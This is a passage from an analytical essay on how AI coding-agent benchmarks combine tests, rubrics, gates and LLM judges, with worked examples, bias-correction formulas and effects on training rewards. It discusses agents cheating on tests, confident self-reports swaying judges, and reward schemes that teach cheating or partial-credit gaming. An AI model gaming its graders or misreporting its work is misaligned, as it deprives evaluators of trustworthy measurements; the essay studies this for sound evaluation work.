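| SlopCodeBench | Hidden tests; erosion and verbosity reported separately | Any failed test at that checkpoint (strict rate) | Each solved checkpoint counts |
| MLE-bench | Accuracy of predictions, then log and copying checks | No medal, or a confirmed violation | Nothing |
| GSO | Correctness tests, speed, then a cheating detector | Wrong output, too little speedup, or a flag (adjusted score) | Nothing |
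| METR's time horizons | Task grader, then human review of flagged runs | Failure or, by default, cheating | Nothing |
| Scylla | Three LLM judges, averaged | No single fault | Every category |
| FrontierCode | Tests, commands, scope checks and LLM verdicts; gates, then weights | A failed gating criterion or, in version 1.1, a flag for consulting the solution | Weighted criteria, once the attempt clears every gate |
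| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Gates, weighted criteria, then caps | A failed gate | Weighted criteria, up to any cap |
| sudo L7 | Tests, log and code as evidence for an LLM judge, then gates | Any gating criterion not fully met | Nothing on the leaderboard |

ImpossibleBench is not in the table because a pass there counts as evidence of cheating.

### Five attempts under four rules

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task. Attempt A is good work, and B works but has mediocre code. C misses a gating criterion. In D, the agent cheated, and a reviewer confirmed it. E is good code that failed an overly strict test. The average in the table gives the tests 60% of the weight and the rubric 40%.

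| Attempt | Tests | Rubric | Tests alone | 60/40 average | Gates, then weighted score | Judge weighs all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | Pass |
| B | Pass | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 | Pass |
| C | Pass | 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | Fail |
| D | Pass | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0 | Fail |
| E | Fail | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | Pass |
| **Result** | | | **80%** | **0.816** | **40% pass, mean score 0.30** | **60%** |

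If A, B and E deserve to pass, the true rate is 60%. Tests alone give the wrong grade to C, D and E.

The average ranks D, the cheating attempt, second. Changing the weights hardly helps. D passed the tests and has a higher rubric score than B and C, so it beats both whatever the weights are, and E overtakes D only if the rubric gets more than about 91% of the weight. The evaluator could subtract points for cheating, but a high enough rubric score would make up for them.

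With a pass mark of 0.60, like Scylla's, this average would pass the same four attempts as tests alone. Passing the tests is worth 0.60, and an attempt that fails them can get at most 0.40, so the rubric affects how the attempts rank but not which ones pass.

The gates' only error is rejecting E. If C's fault capped its score at 0.60 instead of reducing it to zero, C would score higher than B, even though B met every essential requirement. To prevent this, the cap would have to be lower than the score of the worst acceptable patch.

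The judge grades all five correctly, for a pass rate of 60%, only if it recognises D's cheating and works out that E's test is at fault. Accepting D's excuse would raise the rate to 80%, and trusting the test over E's code would lower it to 40%. If the judge makes both mistakes, the rate is still 60%, even though two of the grades are wrong.

### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Let *p* be the share of attempts that deserve to pass, *s* the share of good work that the grader passes and *c* the share of bad work that it fails. Then:

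observed pass rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

If *p* = 0.4, *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8, the grader passes 0.36 of all attempts correctly and 0.12 wrongly, and the observed rate is 0.48. Solving for *p*, as for the cheating rate earlier, recovers the true rate:

*p* = (observed pass rate − (1 − *c*)) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

In this example, the calculation is (0.48 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.40. The denominator, *J*, also measures how much a model can learn from a grader used in training.

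With these error rates, an agent that solves nothing scores 20% and a perfect agent scores 90%, so a 10-point improvement in the true solve rate raises the score by only 7 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the bias depends on the agent. The observed rate is too high when *p* is below (1 − *c*) ÷ (2 − *s* − *c*), which is two-thirds in this example, and too low when *p* is above it. The same grader can therefore score one generation of models too high and the next too low, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

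### Correcting a judge with human labels

The formula requires *s* and *c*, which evaluators usually estimate by having people label a sample of attempts. A small sample makes these estimates uncertain, and a confidence interval should include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide one. Without its adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[*o*(1 − *o*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *p*)²*c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *m*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ *J*²

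Here *o* is the observed pass rate on *n* judged attempts, and people have labelled *m*₀ bad attempts and *m*₁ good ones. Dividing by *J*² makes the estimate unstable when the judge is weak.

Suppose the judge grades 500 attempts and people label another 200, of which 80 are good and 120 bad. If every sample happens to match the true rates, the possible estimates are:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
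|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | 48% | ±4.4 points |
| Judge's verdicts, corrected | 40% | ±9.5 points |
| Human verdicts alone | 40% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 40% | ±5.5 points |

The raw estimate has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. The correction removes the bias, but the 200 human verdicts alone would give a narrower interval. Even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would narrow the corrected interval only to ±7.2 points. With a better judge, for which *s* and *c* were both 0.95, the corrected interval would be ±5.8 points, narrower than with human verdicts alone.

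PPI++, which Fiedler (2026) compares with the correction in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the judge more cautiously:

estimate = human pass rate + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on the other attempts − judge's pass rate on the labelled attempts)

PPI++ starts from the average human verdict and adjusts it if the judge scores the other attempts higher or lower than the labelled ones. The evaluator chooses the weight on this adjustment, *λ*, to minimise the variance of the estimate. Here *λ* is about 0.48, and it would be close to zero for a useless judge. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable as the judge got worse.

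The disadvantage of this correction is that each new model needs its own human labels. One set of labels works for every model only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose model X truly solves 40% of tasks and model Y 35%, but Y's confident reports lower *c*, the share of failed attempts the judge rejects, from 0.8 to 0.7. The judge then passes 48% of X's attempts and 51% of Y's. Correcting both with X's error rates gives 40% and 44%, which widens Y's false lead from 3 points to 4.

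Fiedler found such a reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On the biology questions, one judge's *J* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. This evidence doesn't come from code, but several studies have found that presentation influences judges of code too. Evaluators should therefore estimate *J* separately for each model before they share labels.

Human labels also have limits. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for calibrating judges on human preferences, but warns that it may not help with groups of cases missing from the labelled data. The method also inherits any faults in the labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the right verdict or have a procedure for settling disagreements. This assumption is reasonable for judging whether a program crashes, but less so for judging whether code should be merged,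 since METR's maintainers rejected 15 of 47 reference solutions.

### Why extra gates reject more good work

If an attempt must pass several independent graders, bad work has more chances to fail, and so does good work. The table shows what happens to 100 attempts, 40 of them good, when each gate passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad:

| Gates | False accepts | False rejects | Total errors | Observed pass rate |
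|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 48.0% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 34.8% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 29.6% |

The second gate removes far more errors than it adds. The third makes the grades worse overall because few false accepts are left to remove.

In practice, gates usually check different things, such as whether the bug is gone and whether the agent reported its work honestly. An attempt in sudo L7 has to pass about six gates. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, flawless work passes all six with a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To raise that to 95%, each verdict would have to be right about 99.1% of the time.

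If a judge errs on 5% of verdicts and a scheme has six gating criteria, work with exactly one gating fault passes only if the judge misses that fault and makes no mistake on the other five criteria. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95⁵, or about 4%. A scheme with many gates therefore tends to understate what agents can do, even if each verdict is equally likely to err in either direction.

The published scores put a rough limit on how often the judge's errors can fail good work. Engineers agreed with Heiner and colleagues' candidate judges on about 85% of individual verdicts. If the production judge wrongly failed good work 15% of the time on each gating criterion, independently, even flawless work would pass only 38% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 passes 52.2% of the time, so false rejections on gating criteria are evidently rarer than that, or they tend to fall on the same submissions.

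### Errors that occur together

When work must pass a long chain of gates, correlated errors wrongly reject less good work than independent errors do. Suppose a judge gets all six verdicts wrong on 5% of attempts and makes no other mistakes. Each verdict is still 95% reliable, but flawless work passes 95% of the time, instead of the 74% expected if the errors were independent.

They also make a second opinion less useful. If two graders each accept a share *a* of bad work and the correlation between their verdicts on it is *ρ*, both accept the same bad attempt with probability:

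*a*² + *ρa*(1 − *a*)

Two gates that each accept 20% of bad work (*a* = 0.2) both accept 4% of it if their errors are independent and 12% if the errors have a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5. If their verdicts on good work are equally correlated, the two gates make 13 errors in 100 attempts, compared with 10 if the verdicts are independent.

Running the same judge again adds little. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of codebase questions, test writing and refactoring, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times. All five runs agreed on 99.2% of 510 verdicts, so a majority vote could have changed only about four of them. Two other judges in the study agreed with human graders at kappas of 0.78 and 0.84, so a consistent judge can still be wrong. Shi and colleagues use a fixed program to combine several runs of their judge, and also report how consistent the runs are.

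Different models may make different mistakes. In Scylla's trial, Claude Opus 4.5 was the strictest judge and Claude Haiku 4.5 the most generous, and averaging their scores with the third judge's offset some of that difference. But all three judges come from Anthropic, and the trial had only seven attempts at a program that prints "Hello, World!", so it provides almost no evidence about real tasks.

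Test errors can be perfectly correlated, because a faulty test fails the same correct solution every time. On one ExpertCrowd-SWE task, about cancelling jobs in the Asynq queueing library, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present this as a gate catching a real fault. That may be right, but the scores would look the same if the gate had rejected a valid design that both models prefer. They plan to have an independent judge audit the graders.

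Tests and a judge make a better pair than two judges because they tend to fail for different reasons. Evaluators can also use disagreements between the two graders to decide which attempts people should review. If the graders' errors are independent and occur at rates like those in the table, they disagree on about 26 of 100 attempts. If a person settles those correctly, about 3 wrong grades remain, compared with 10 when an attempt is marked correct only if it passes both graders.

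### Missing verdicts and discarded attempts

A formula also needs a rule for missing verdicts. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark of building business software, removes a criterion from both the points earned and the points available if the judge's reply is unreadable or the service is down. Under that rule, the second shop attempt in the FrontierCode example would rise from 0.8 to 1.0 if the judge failed to respond on the criterion the attempt missed. Counting a missing verdict as a failure would lower other agents' scores because of a grading fault, so running the judge again is fairer than either rule.

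Discarding whole attempts can affect scores more. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and re-ran attempts that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running out of steps is arguably the agent's failure. If Opus's 27 attempts had counted as zeros, its score would have fallen from 67.3% to roughly 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra's 63.7%. Some of those attempts would probably have earned partial credit, so scoring them as they stood would have lowered its score by somewhat less. sudo L7 also re-runs attempts that reach its five-hour limit.

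### What repeated attempts can tell

When a benchmark has *N* tasks and an agent makes *k* attempts at each, the 95% interval around a pass rate *p* is approximately:

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ (*kN*))

*ρ* is now the correlation between two attempts at the same task. For sudo L7, with 60 tasks and three attempts at each, the interval at a 50% pass rate is ±10.3 points if *ρ* = 0.5. Ten attempts per task would narrow it only to ±9.4, while spreading the original 180 attempts over 180 different tasks would narrow it to ±7.3. Adding tasks therefore helps more than adding attempts, although tasks take far more work to write.

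The ExpertCrowd-SWE results show the same pattern. Repeating the attempts on a fixed set of tasks gives intervals of ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, while allowing for a different choice of tasks widens them to ±3.3 to ±5.5 points. A leaderboard that reports only the narrower intervals makes its rankings look more certain than they are.

Comparing two models task by task removes some of this uncertainty, because both attempt the same hard tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the intervals for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max overlap, but the paired comparison puts Gemini ahead by 3.0 to 11.0 points. The paired comparison of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is inconclusive, because the interval for their difference, −1.4 to +9.7 points, includes zero.

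Repeated attempts also show how consistent an agent is. Opus 5.5 earned full credit on at least one of five attempts for 47 tasks, and on all five for 9. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once for 36 tasks and all five times for 15. Someone who can check several solutions and keep the best might prefer Opus, while someone who will use the first answer might prefer Astra.

Grading errors distort both counts. Suppose a grader's errors are independent. If it accepts 20% of bad work, an agent that can never solve a task will still appear to solve it at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. If it accepts 90% of good work, an agent that always solves the task will appear to solve it in all five attempts only 59% of the time.

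Evaluators with a limited budget have to choose between grading one attempt several times and running more attempts. Heiner and colleagues switched from grading one attempt three times to grading three attempts once each. This makes sense for estimating a pass rate, because new attempts average out random variation in both the agent and the judge, but it makes each grade less reliable.

### One number or several

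Anyone choosing a model eventually has to rank the candidates, and a single score makes that easy. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing models. When several scores are published, each company can advertise the one on which it does best.

A score with partial credit can distinguish models that a pass rate cannot. Four of the models on ExpertCrowd-SWE earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts, but their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to pass rates, because full credit requires meeting every criterion, while a FrontierCode patch can pass with minor faults. Partial credit can also be misleading. A user can't merge a third of a working change, so a score of 33% may correspond to very little usable software.

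A single score leaves out the reasons behind it. Epoch AI, for example, shows FrontierCode's weighted score without the pass rate. Ganhotra describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees a 70% score and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that some passes may come from memorised solutions.

The weights in a combined score also reflect the evaluator's judgment, which isn't visible in the score itself. In the five-attempt example, giving the rubric more than two-thirds of the weight moves E above B. Either order can be reasonable, depending on how much the evaluator trusts the tests relative to the rubric.

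The formula sometimes matters less than these arguments suggest, and the criteria often explain a score better than the weights do. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, gates zeroed 2.3% of attempts and capping criteria reduced the scores of another 7.8%. Removing both rules would raise the models' scores by 1.1 to 3.7 points and leave the ranking unchanged. The strongest models would gain most, because their penalised attempts had earned the most credit before the penalties. Cognition kept the same formula for FrontierCode 2.0, but the harder tasks and stricter criteria lowered scores sharply.

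A good compromise is to rank models by a pass rate with gates and to publish the test results, the cheating rate and the quality scores of passing work beside it. Evaluators should also store the verdict on every criterion, as sudo L7 does.

### Tests or judges, for scores and for training

Tests take much more work to write than to run. For each ExpertCrowd-SWE task, an engineer writes a grader that must give the reference solution full marks and the untouched project zero. For many tasks, it must also correctly score alternative solutions and deliberate cheats. ExpertCrowd-SWE limits LLM judges to 0.85% of its total weight because of concerns about bias and reliability.

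A judge avoids some of that preparation but adds time and expense to every attempt. Scylla's three judges took 128 to 178 seconds per attempt, or 77% to 86% of the total time, while the agent took 25 to 41 seconds. The judges' share would be smaller on harder tasks, but a training run that grades many thousands of attempts would still incur the time and expense of judging each one.

Training also changes which errors matter. In the kind of reinforcement learning described earlier, a model learns to repeat attempts that earned more than the group's average. The five attempts would have these advantages over the average, with a judge that makes no mistakes:

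| Attempt | Tests alone | 60/40 average | Gates, then weighted score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good work | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| B: mediocre code | +0.20 | −0.02 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| C: misses a gating criterion | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| D: cheated | +0.20 | +0.14 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| E: good code, strict test | −0.80 | −0.42 | −0.30 | +0.40 |

Scoring by tests alone or by a weighted average trains the model to cheat and to avoid writing good code like E's. Gates discourage cheating and reward A much more than B, but they still punish E. The judge rewards all the good work, but a pass-or-fail verdict rewards A's and B's code equally.

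Strict gates can also hinder training, because if every attempt at a task scores zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that task. Grok 4.6 earned full credit at least once on only 4 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, so it would have learned nothing from the other 96 if only full credit were rewarded. Partial credit provides a training signal on those tasks, but it can also teach a model to earn points for the easy parts and leave the main problem unsolved.

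Tests and judges both become less reliable when a model trains against them, but tests are easier to fix. A developer can reproduce a test's fault, correct it and regrade old attempts, whereas a judge's bias toward confident wording has no equally simple fix. For training, tests should therefore grade whatever they can check, a judge should grade only the criteria that need interpretation, and people should audit a sample of the judge's verdicts.

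A scoring rule that works for a leaderboard may not work for training. Heiner and colleagues rank models by whether they clear every gate, but sudo L7 also produces a reward that gives partial credit based on the severity of each criterion.
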